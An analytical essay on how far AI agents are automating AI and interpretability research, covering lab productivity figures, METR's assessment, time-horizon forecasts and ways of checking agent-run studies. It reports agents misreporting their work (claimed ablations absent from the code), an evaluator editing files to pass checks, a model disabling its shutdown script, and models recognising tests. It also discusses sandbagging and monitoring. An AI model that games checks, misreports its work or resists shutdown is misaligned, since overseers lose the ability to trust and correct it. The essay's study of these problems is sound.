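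Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that faster coding can't raise code output very far if other work is a strict bottleneck. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the day coding and half on other work, and each project needs both in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, the engineer could spend the whole day on the other work and finish twice as many projects, with twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that projects now include code they would once have done without, or that AI has sped up the other work too.

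Some of Anthropic's examples fit the first explanation. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, and it wouldn't have been done otherwise. The work was useful, but it is little evidence of who comes up with the research ideas.

The company also polled 130 people from its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research was more sceptical in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and asked the company for precise definitions and its own considered estimate. Respondents to a separate METR survey (2026) thought AI had made them 3 times as fast but had raised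 the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

### Improving on a researcher's wrong turn

One test in *When AI builds itself* does concern judgement. It uses real sessions from early 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing:

1. Find a moment where the researcher went off in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. There were 129 of these.
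2. Show a model only the work up to that moment and ask what it would do next.
3. Have a separate Claude, which can see how the session turned out, judge whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step.

Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, Opus 4.6 55%, Opus 4.7 59% and Mythos Preview 64%.

These percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the researcher had chosen badly. It ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the models won only about 20% of the time. Both kinds of moment occur in ordinary research. If researchers choose badly in a share p of cases, then the model's overall win rate is roughly

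win rate = 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p)

If the researchers chose badly in 30% of cases, the model would win 33% of the time. It would win half the time only if they chose badly in more than two-thirds of cases. These estimates are rough, because the 20% figure covers several models and Anthropic picked fairly clear cases of both good and bad choices.

The rise is more informative than the level because each model was tested on the same moments. It is still a fairly small change for 129 cases, about two standard errors if the two models' results are independent. The judge is a Claude model and may rate newer Claude models' answers higher for reasons unrelated to quality. The second set of moments shows that the judge doesn't always favor the model, but it could still favor one model over another.

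A bigger limitation for interpretability is that somebody had already chosen the problem. A researcher whose experiment on an attention head fails can try another head, another dataset or a different way of dividing up the network. The judge has only the results of what the researcher actually tried. It can recognise a quicker way to reach those results, but if a model proposes giving up on heads altogether, the judge has no outcome to compare this with. The test therefore measures judgement within an investigation, which is valuable, but provides little evidence about levels 3 and 4.

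Anthropic also describes a project from April 2026 on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor and a properly trained strong model. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and a group of agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

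The company thinks people are still better at picking important problems, knowing which results to believe and recognising when to give up on an approach. It gives two reasons why this may not slow progress much. One is that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The other is that models may eventually acquire research taste, as they did the ability to explain jokes.

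Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. The bottleneck there may be knowing which ideas deserve the effort.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assessed Anthropic between August and October 2026, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access and free model use.

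Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
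| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, including other developers' models | 1.4 |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace.

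METR also reports that AI can't yet produce major advances on its own in the parts of model training that matter most, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". One researcher said in an interview that implementing a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never got done, and that people now test many more ideas (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). It sounds like people are testing more of their own ideas and agents are implementing them. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

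Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, draws a stronger conclusion from the same figures. Capabilities improve through more training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half the growth and only methods sped up, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (½ + ½ × 3 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better methods require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't change, progress grows with the square root of labour, so improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because ideas become harder to find.

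A tenfold gain would be important evidence about human concepts. If researchers used to spend a fifth of their time choosing directions, and that work still took as long as before, they could become at most five times faster overall. For a tenfold gain, AI would have to be speeding up the choice itself or replacing part of it with trial and error. But the estimate depends on a simple model of research and on an uncertain doubling. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which agrees with Cotra's figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

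Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets the loss of the bottleneck analysis, which could have helped show whether ideas, compute or something else limits the company's research. METR still concluded that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the findings extend to more complex work.

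### Counting tokens at OpenAI and code changes at Google DeepMind

*Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that OpenAI had built an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) called the post unusually granular. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher by agent use was spending more than $600 a day on agents at the prices customers pay.

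OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using an Epoch AI scheme that separates deciding what to work on from designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens, which fits OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

The token count is weak support for that statement, though, because choosing a direction takes few tokens. An agent might propose a new unit of analysis in 200 tokens and then use two million to test it. Planning would be 0.01% of its output, even though the proposal was the most valuable thing it did. Counting decisions would be more informative.

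OpenAI also found that in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An intervention could be conceptual input, such as a warning that the whole question is wrong, but it could also be as minor as a reminder about a file's location.

Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account in October, according to the news site Decrypt. The company said AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and it saw no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. A month later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. If AI can write most of the code at both companies while progress doubles at one and does not noticeably accelerate at the other, the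 share of code written by AI is weak evidence of how fast research is moving, and even weaker evidence of where ideas come from.

### Applying the figures to interpretability

Neither Anthropic's June account nor OpenAI's post gives separate figures for interpretability, but Anthropic's J-space paper, published in July, provides one example. Claude was writing most of the company's code by then, yet the paper's contributions statement credits two people with the central ideas. A laboratory can evidently automate most of its programming while people still supply the concepts.

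METR's doubling also can't simply be applied to interpretability, because it measures progress in a field where researchers can use a score to sort good ideas from bad ones. If a team has a hundred ideas for improving the models it trains, agents can implement all of them and keep whichever raise the benchmark results, without anyone knowing in advance which are good. Interpretability has no single score for judging units of analysis. Suppose agents produced a hundred candidate units in a week and a researcher needed two days to judge whether each one explained anything new. Judging them all would take 200 working days, so most would wait in a queue.

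The comparison is less unfavourable for some parts of the field. Agents can score a neuron description by how well it predicts the neuron's activity, and they can score a sparse autoencoder by how well it recovers known directions in artificial data. This work may well speed up as much as model training has, or more, because many of the experiments are small and need little compute. Most of it belongs at levels 1 and 2, or improves the methods for finding a unit that people have already chosen.

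Anthropic's argument that big ideas arrive years apart also seems weaker for interpretability. Researchers proposed features and circuits in 2020, turned to sparse autoencoders in 2023 and parameter components in 2025, and in 2026 introduced J-space and returned to the neuron. These ideas are smaller than the transformer, but each changed what researchers looked for, and they have come every few years or faster. A field that changes its unit of analysis this often has less time to benefit from small improvements to any one of them. But several of these ideas adapted older work, so an agent might find one of the next ones by trying many small variations.

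The numbers on judgement suggest that agents will take over more of the choices inside an interpretability study, such as which control to run or when to stop pursuing a feature. Even the models Anthropic tested in spring 2026 were sometimes better than a researcher at noticing a detour, and newer ones are probably better still. Leaving these choices to agents would prevent a lot of wasted work, but people would still decide what the study should look for.

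### What laboratories could disclose instead

A simple register of projects would provide better evidence than any of the figures above. For each project, a laboratory would record who first wrote down the question, who proposed the unit and the test of success, and who approved the work. It would also need to list the proposals it turned down.

The share of projects that agents originate can overstate their role in choosing research directions. Suppose an interpretability group starts 100 projects in a year, 30 of which agents originated. If people picked those 30 from 3,000 agent proposals and the other 70 from 140 human ones, they accepted 1% of the agents' ideas and 50% of their colleagues', so people were still doing much of the choosing. The group could test whether this difference in acceptance rates was justified by hiding the origin of some proposals from whoever selects them.

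The register should also record what happens to the projects after they end. If other teams were using the results of 6 of the 30 agent projects and 14 of the 70 human projects two years later, both groups would have a success rate of 20%. With so few projects, the underlying rates could still differ by about 15 percentage points, and several laboratories would have to pool their data to estimate the difference more precisely.

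Anthropic could make its next-step test more informative by using random moments instead of ones it knows went badly. It could also run the test at the start of a project by showing a model everything the team knew before choosing a question, asking it to propose its own, and funding some of the model's choices alongside the team's. This would cost far more than asking a judge to compare two suggestions, but it would produce actual results for both the model's questions and the team's.

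Redwood Research suggested that a third party survey or interview staff at the companies. An outside group could similarly check a sample of the register's entries against the original logs. Secrecy would be less of an obstacle than it was for METR's assessment, because a count of projects that began with an agent's idea reveals nothing about how to train a better model, and interpretability teams already publish much of their work.

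## How long people may still need to choose the units

The companies' figures describe what agents do now and give no date for when agents might choose the units themselves. *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a 2025 case study, does give a date range, forecasting that agents will be able to develop new interpretability paradigms between 2027 and 2030 if researchers can score a unit of analysis without human judgment.

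### Scoring a unit by what it helps predict

The case study proposes training agents to do interpretability research in much the same way as developers train models to write code, by rewarding whatever passes a test. One round works like this:

1. A research agent writes a method for analysing a network, which can use all of the network's weights and activations.
2. The method runs once and stores a description of the network, much as researchers train an SAE once and then reuse it.
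3. A second agent attempts a set of prediction tasks, with and without the description. The research agent has never seen these tasks.
4. The method earns a reward for making the second agent more accurate and for saving it compute.
5. The reward trains the research agent, and the next round begins.

With a flat charge for compute, the reward is:

reward = average over tasks of [(accuracy with − accuracy without) + λ × (compute without − compute with)]

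Here λ is the amount of accuracy that one unit of compute is worth. The compute used in step 2 is free.

The tasks concern only the network's behaviour. One is to estimate how well the network would do with the best possible prompt. Another is to predict which of several new training examples would improve it most. Finding the right answers by brute force takes a lot of computation, but researchers only have to do it once and can then use the answers to score any number of methods. The case study estimates that about 25 tasks would be enough.

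As in the interpretability experiment described earlier, no task mentions neurons or features, so a method can divide the network in any way, including ways that nobody has named. Hiding the tasks from the research agent also stops it from building a separate classifier for each one. The case study rules out language models as judges because the agent might learn to exploit their biases instead of explaining the network.

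Some invented results show how the comparison would work:

| Description given to the second agent | Accuracy | GPU-hours | Reward if λ = 0.01 | Reward if λ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| SAE features | 0.56 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| The research agent's own unit | 0.62 | 8 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The agent's unit scores better when the compute penalty λ is small and SAE features score better when it is large, so human opinion still affects the result through the choice of λ. According to the case study, the penalty may only work if somebody tunes it precisely, and doing this by experiment could be too expensive. People also write the tasks. The scheme could therefore automate level 3 but would leave much of level 4 to people.

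A commenter raised a different problem, which is that the second agent stays the same throughout but has to use whatever the research agent invents. If it has read the existing literature, it will know how to use SAE features but perhaps not something new. A fair test would let each method come with its own instructions.

### What the training might produce

The case study then assumes that the training succeeds, so that agents' methods far outperform human ones. Under that assumption, it gives a credence for each kind of method that might result.

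| Outcome | Credence |
|---|---|
| A complete translation of the network into parts that match a known ontology | 5% |
| New parts, such as circuits or features, that explain much of the network's performance | 35% |
| A collection of task-specific tools with no common level of analysis | 25% |
| Methods that look only at behaviour beat interpretability on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

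Even someone optimistic about automation gives only a 40% chance to the two outcomes that would clearly supply units. In the 35% outcome, the discovered parts might perform only as well as the network would if it were trained with a tenth of the compute. SAE reconstructions of GPT-4's activations lost about that much performance, but the discovered parts would also have to explain how the network computes.

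The new units might also suit only questions like those used to produce them. According to the case study, they should help distinguish a model that deliberately underperforms from one that simply fails, because some training tasks involve estimating a model's best performance, but they are much less likely to help detect a plan that spans a far longer period than any of the training inputs.

### Updating the forecast

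The forecast assumes that developing a new paradigm, roughly level 3 work, requires a time horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours. The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. The case study assumed that the horizon would double every 100 to 250 days, and concluded that automation had a 66% chance of arriving in 2027–2030.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. If this continues, the wait for any longer horizon is:

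months = 3.6 × log₂(hours needed / 27)

By this calculation, models would reach 40 hours in about 2 months (January 2027) and 1,000 hours in about 19 months (June 2028). They would reach 200 hours, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, in autumn 2027.

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant, that succeeding half the time is enough, and that the horizon for inventing units is the same as for METR's mostly software tasks. The dates move when these assumptions change:

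| Assumption | 40 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR's November figures | January 2027 | June 2028 |
| Doubling every 89 days | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| Doubling every 7 months | March 2027 | December 2029 |
| Doubling every 250 days | April 2027 | June 2030 |
| True horizon 2.3 times shorter | May 2027 | October 2028 |
| Horizon for inventing units 100 times shorter | January 2029 | June 2030 |
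| Horizon of 12 minutes | March 2029 | July 2030 |

The 89-day figure is METR's (2026) January estimate of the doubling time since 2024. Its older estimate was seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute. Growth had not slowed by November. The analysis put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

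The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), in which ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, but an error by a factor of 2.3 moves the dates by only about four months.

A hundredfold gap in time horizons between kinds of work is also realistic. In a January note, METR (2026) warned that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

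*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Its ratios imply that models could do only about 12 minutes of real work at OpenAI and 9 at Google with 80% success. These results differ from METR's figure partly because 80% success is a stricter standard than METR's 50%.

If models' time horizon is 100 times shorter for inventing units than for writing software, the dates move back by only two years, as long as both horizons double at the same rate. A slower rate would delay the dates more. A horizon that started at 12 minutes and doubled every seven months would not reach 1,000 hours until 2034. Naam reports that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

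The dates could also be too late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define its arrival roughly as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AIs. If they are right, agents will probably be choosing units before METR's trend reaches 1,000 hours.

### Tasks without an answer key

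METR measures its time horizons on tasks with checkable answers, but feedback on a choice of unit is slow and disputed, as shown by how the neuron fell from favour in 2020 and partly returned in 2026. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, says reinforcement learning can't easily improve work such as choosing a new research direction, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* says progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify as it has in coding and mathematics.

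Besides METR's test of whether models can design evaluations, two other recent evaluations support this caution. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

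The 50% success rate is another problem. People can run an agent's programs to see which ones work, but they may need years to find out which of its units are good, and will build research on some of the bad ones in the meantime. METR similarly argued in its January note that some tasks whose results are hard to verify need a success rate above 98% to be worth automating.

It is also unclear what a horizon of 1,000 hours means. Most human projects of that length involve collaboration, while METR's tasks are self-contained. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. There is little data on whether increases beyond 27 hours are harder still.

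The case study addresses most of this by turning the choice of unit into a task with checkable answers. If its reward works, METR's trend is a reasonable guide, and agents might propose good units some time between 2028 and 2030. If the reward doesn't work, the trend is weak evidence about level 3, and there is no comparable trend for judgement. The case study doesn't claim that its dates apply to research that can't be verified automatically. One of its examples of such research is turning a vague concept into something measurable, which is close to level 4.

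### Research that is hard to supervise

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains what could go wrong without a reliable score. It calls a task crisp if experts can verify success, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a picture, which most people can do without being able to say exactly how. The difficult cases are those in which human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light, despite a lack of evidence. An agent trained on their approval would have become very good at research based on that false belief.

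Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute focus mainly on safety assessments, which estimate whether a new model is covertly pursuing its own goals. But they also describe a later stage of automation in which agents work at levels 3 and 4, inventing research paradigms and metrics while people act rather like a funding body. They expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones, because training on approval selects for errors that reviewers miss, and agents may make mistakes no person would think to look for. The agents' arguments may also use concepts that people can't follow. A flawed metric would do the most damage, because all research optimising for it would inherit the flaw.

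Agreement among many studies may offer little protection against error if the studies share a flaw. Suppose ten studies find a model safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong about once in ten million cases. But if they all rely on the same agent-made unit, and that unit has a 10% chance of missing the dangerous mechanism, all ten will be wrong at least 10% of the time. Copies of one model may also share unwritten assumptions, which are harder to notice than a shared unit.

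An agent trained to predict the results of thousands of interventions may learn what makes a unit good, even in cases that nobody can score. Bowkis and colleagues agree that judgement might transfer in this way, but point out that researchers can't confirm that it has without some way to judge the harder task. They suggest practising on research completed after a model's training data end, where the answer is known. Like the withheld-concept test, this approach has few cases to draw on.

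Another option is to split the judgement into smaller ones, an approach known as scalable oversight. "Is this a good unit?" could become "does it recur when we retrain?", "does removing it have the predicted effect?" and "does it beat a random direction?" These are easier to answer, but someone still has to decide how to weigh the answers and how to combine them when they are related. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods for splitting judgements don't handle this well.

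The optimist can also point out that physics eventually abandoned the aether. Bowkis and colleagues answer that alignment researchers may not have time to correct a similar mistake, because one overconfident assessment could lead to the deployment of a dangerous model. This is a strong argument against relying on a new unit when deciding whether to deploy a model, but a much weaker one against letting agents propose units for ordinary research, where a bad choice wastes time and money but can be reversed.

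### Who checks the agents?

Tan (2025) argued in a November talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the bottleneck had already moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. Tan calls interpretability a "dream problem" for agents because the experiments need only a model and some compute, and the findings can be tested with interventions. But the agents' reports weren't reliable. Some described ablation studies (removing a component to see what changes) that weren't in the code.

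Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, a paper that Tan co-wrote, describe a system called MechEvalAgent that checks the code and data as well as the report. It asks about three things:

1. Coherence: does the code follow the plan, and do the results support the conclusions?
2. Reproducibility: does the code run, and does an agent that hasn't seen the report get the same results?
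3. Generalisability: does the finding hold for another model, new data or a related task?

Bai and colleagues tested it on 30 interpretability studies. Agents had done ten replications and ten open-ended projects, and people had done the other ten. More than 90% of the studies had at least one reproducibility failure. Some failures were as minor as a missing software package, but others undermined the result. One agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that had scored −4.2% on the measure of how much of the model's performance it preserved. In another study, removing the supposed circuit had 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

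Human experts used the same checklists and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had missed. It took less than half an hour on most of the agents' studies, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours per study. When it couldn't read or run the code, its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45%.

The experts alone found 20 problems, MechEvalAgent alone found 51, and both found 67. If each missed problems independently of the other, both would have missed about 15 more (20 × 51 / 67). The true number is probably higher, since subtle problems are hard for both to find. The experts were also authors of the paper, and only one of them reviewed each study.

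A tool like this could reduce the number of agent-made units that people need to review, by discarding those whose code doesn't do what the report claims. But none of its checks tests whether the study divided the network sensibly. The generalisability check comes closest, and there the experts and the system differed on what counted as a new method or a real test on a new model. Bai and colleagues would leave judgements of novelty, contribution and framing to people. The system also needs supervision, since in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass. Tan says nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator. The circuits that Haklay and colleagues used illustrate the difficulty, because some of the published explanations they graded against were doubtful.

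### Units that people can't understand

If an agent's unit passes all these checks and predicts a network's behaviour better than any unit people have devised, it is good enough for some purposes even if nobody can say what it represents. For example, developers can use a monitor that flags deliberate underperformance without being able to describe the directions it reads, just as a doctor can use a blood test without knowing why the marker rises.

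The doctor, however, has records of many earlier patients, while a safety researcher wants to know how a model will behave in situations that have never occurred. Good predictions on past tasks give limited assurance about those situations. If people understand what a unit means, they can work out where it should stop applying. Otherwise, they have to wait for it to fail, and they can't tell whether a failure comes from the unit or from how someone used it.

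People may not immediately understand the best methods that agents discover. According to the case study, they will probably study these methods and absorb what they can, but this could take more than a year. Agents could help by explaining the units in ordinary language, but checking would again be difficult, since an explanation can be clear and persuasive but still wrong.

How long people will need to choose the units depends partly on what interpretability is for. If its purpose is prediction, people could stop choosing units as soon as agents' units predict better than theirs. If its purpose is to help people understand networks, people will have to judge whether a unit helps them, however good the agents become. They would no longer need to invent the units, but they would still have some say in which ones the field adopted.

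### Working without a complete ontology

The field may need new units less than this discussion assumes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind, explains why their team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a "proxy task" (a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress on the problem), and try the simplest methods first.

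The team's experience with SAEs was a large part of the reason. They spent much of 2024 improving measures such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations, but learned little about whether SAEs were useful. They learned more from proxy tasks. They had expected classifiers built on a few SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but when researchers already knew what they wanted to study, building a dataset for it worked better.

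The essay's main example needed very little ontology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction linked to this recognition and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. Without looking inside the network, they read the model's reasoning, concluded that it was confused about which instruction came first, and confirmed this by rewording the prompt.

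If this view is right, human concepts may stop limiting useful work well before anyone finds the correct units. Agents are already good at improving a score, and a proxy task gives them one. But people would still have to choose the problem and notice when the proxy task no longer measured progress on it. The essay's example of this risk is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

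*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply to the essay, objects that understanding a network and improving a metric are separate goals, and that the metric takes priority whenever researchers pursue both. Researchers then keep methods that beat a baseline, whether or not those methods explain anything. Another critic doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and want some of the field to continue it, but they think too many researchers already prefer it.

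Their advice on timing is harder to reconcile with how people have found new units. The team aims to get a good signal on a new direction within two weeks and to drop it if nothing encouraging has appeared. That suits projects with quick feedback, but agents already seem to abandon unfamiliar ideas too early. The essay also describes a different approach at Anthropic, where Jack Lindsey's team explores freely and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check. Lindsey later helped conceive the Jacobian lens, which did poorly on the most obvious metric.

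### What researchers should do in the meantime

| View | Advice for now | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| *Prospects for Alignment Automation* | Write hidden prediction tasks and settle how to charge for compute | Agents find tools that score well and explain nothing |
| Bowkis and colleagues | Test whether agents' judgement transfers, using problems with known answers | Useful automation waits for methods that may take years |
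| Tan; Bai and colleagues | Make agents hand over plans, code and data, and build systems to check them | Well-checked studies of the wrong unit |
| *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* | Choose a safety problem and a proxy task, then try simple methods | A better unit never gets the time it needs |

Most of this advice is compatible. A set of hidden prediction tasks would give agents a reward, give Bowkis and colleagues cases with known answers, and serve as a proxy task for anyone trying to anticipate a model's behaviour. Researchers can write the tasks before they agree on the right unit. The tasks would still be useful if agents improve more slowly than expected, because human proposals need the same test.

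The main disagreement is over how much effort people should still put into inventing units themselves, and the answer depends on when models reach 1,000 hours. A two-year search for a new unit that starts in January 2027 would end six months after that point on METR's current trend, but about five years before it on the slowest estimate above. Given that uncertainty, it would be a mistake for the field to stop looking for units. But people who are equally able to look for a unit or write good tests for one should probably write the tests, since only a few groups have worked on them and agents can't make much progress on level 3 without them.
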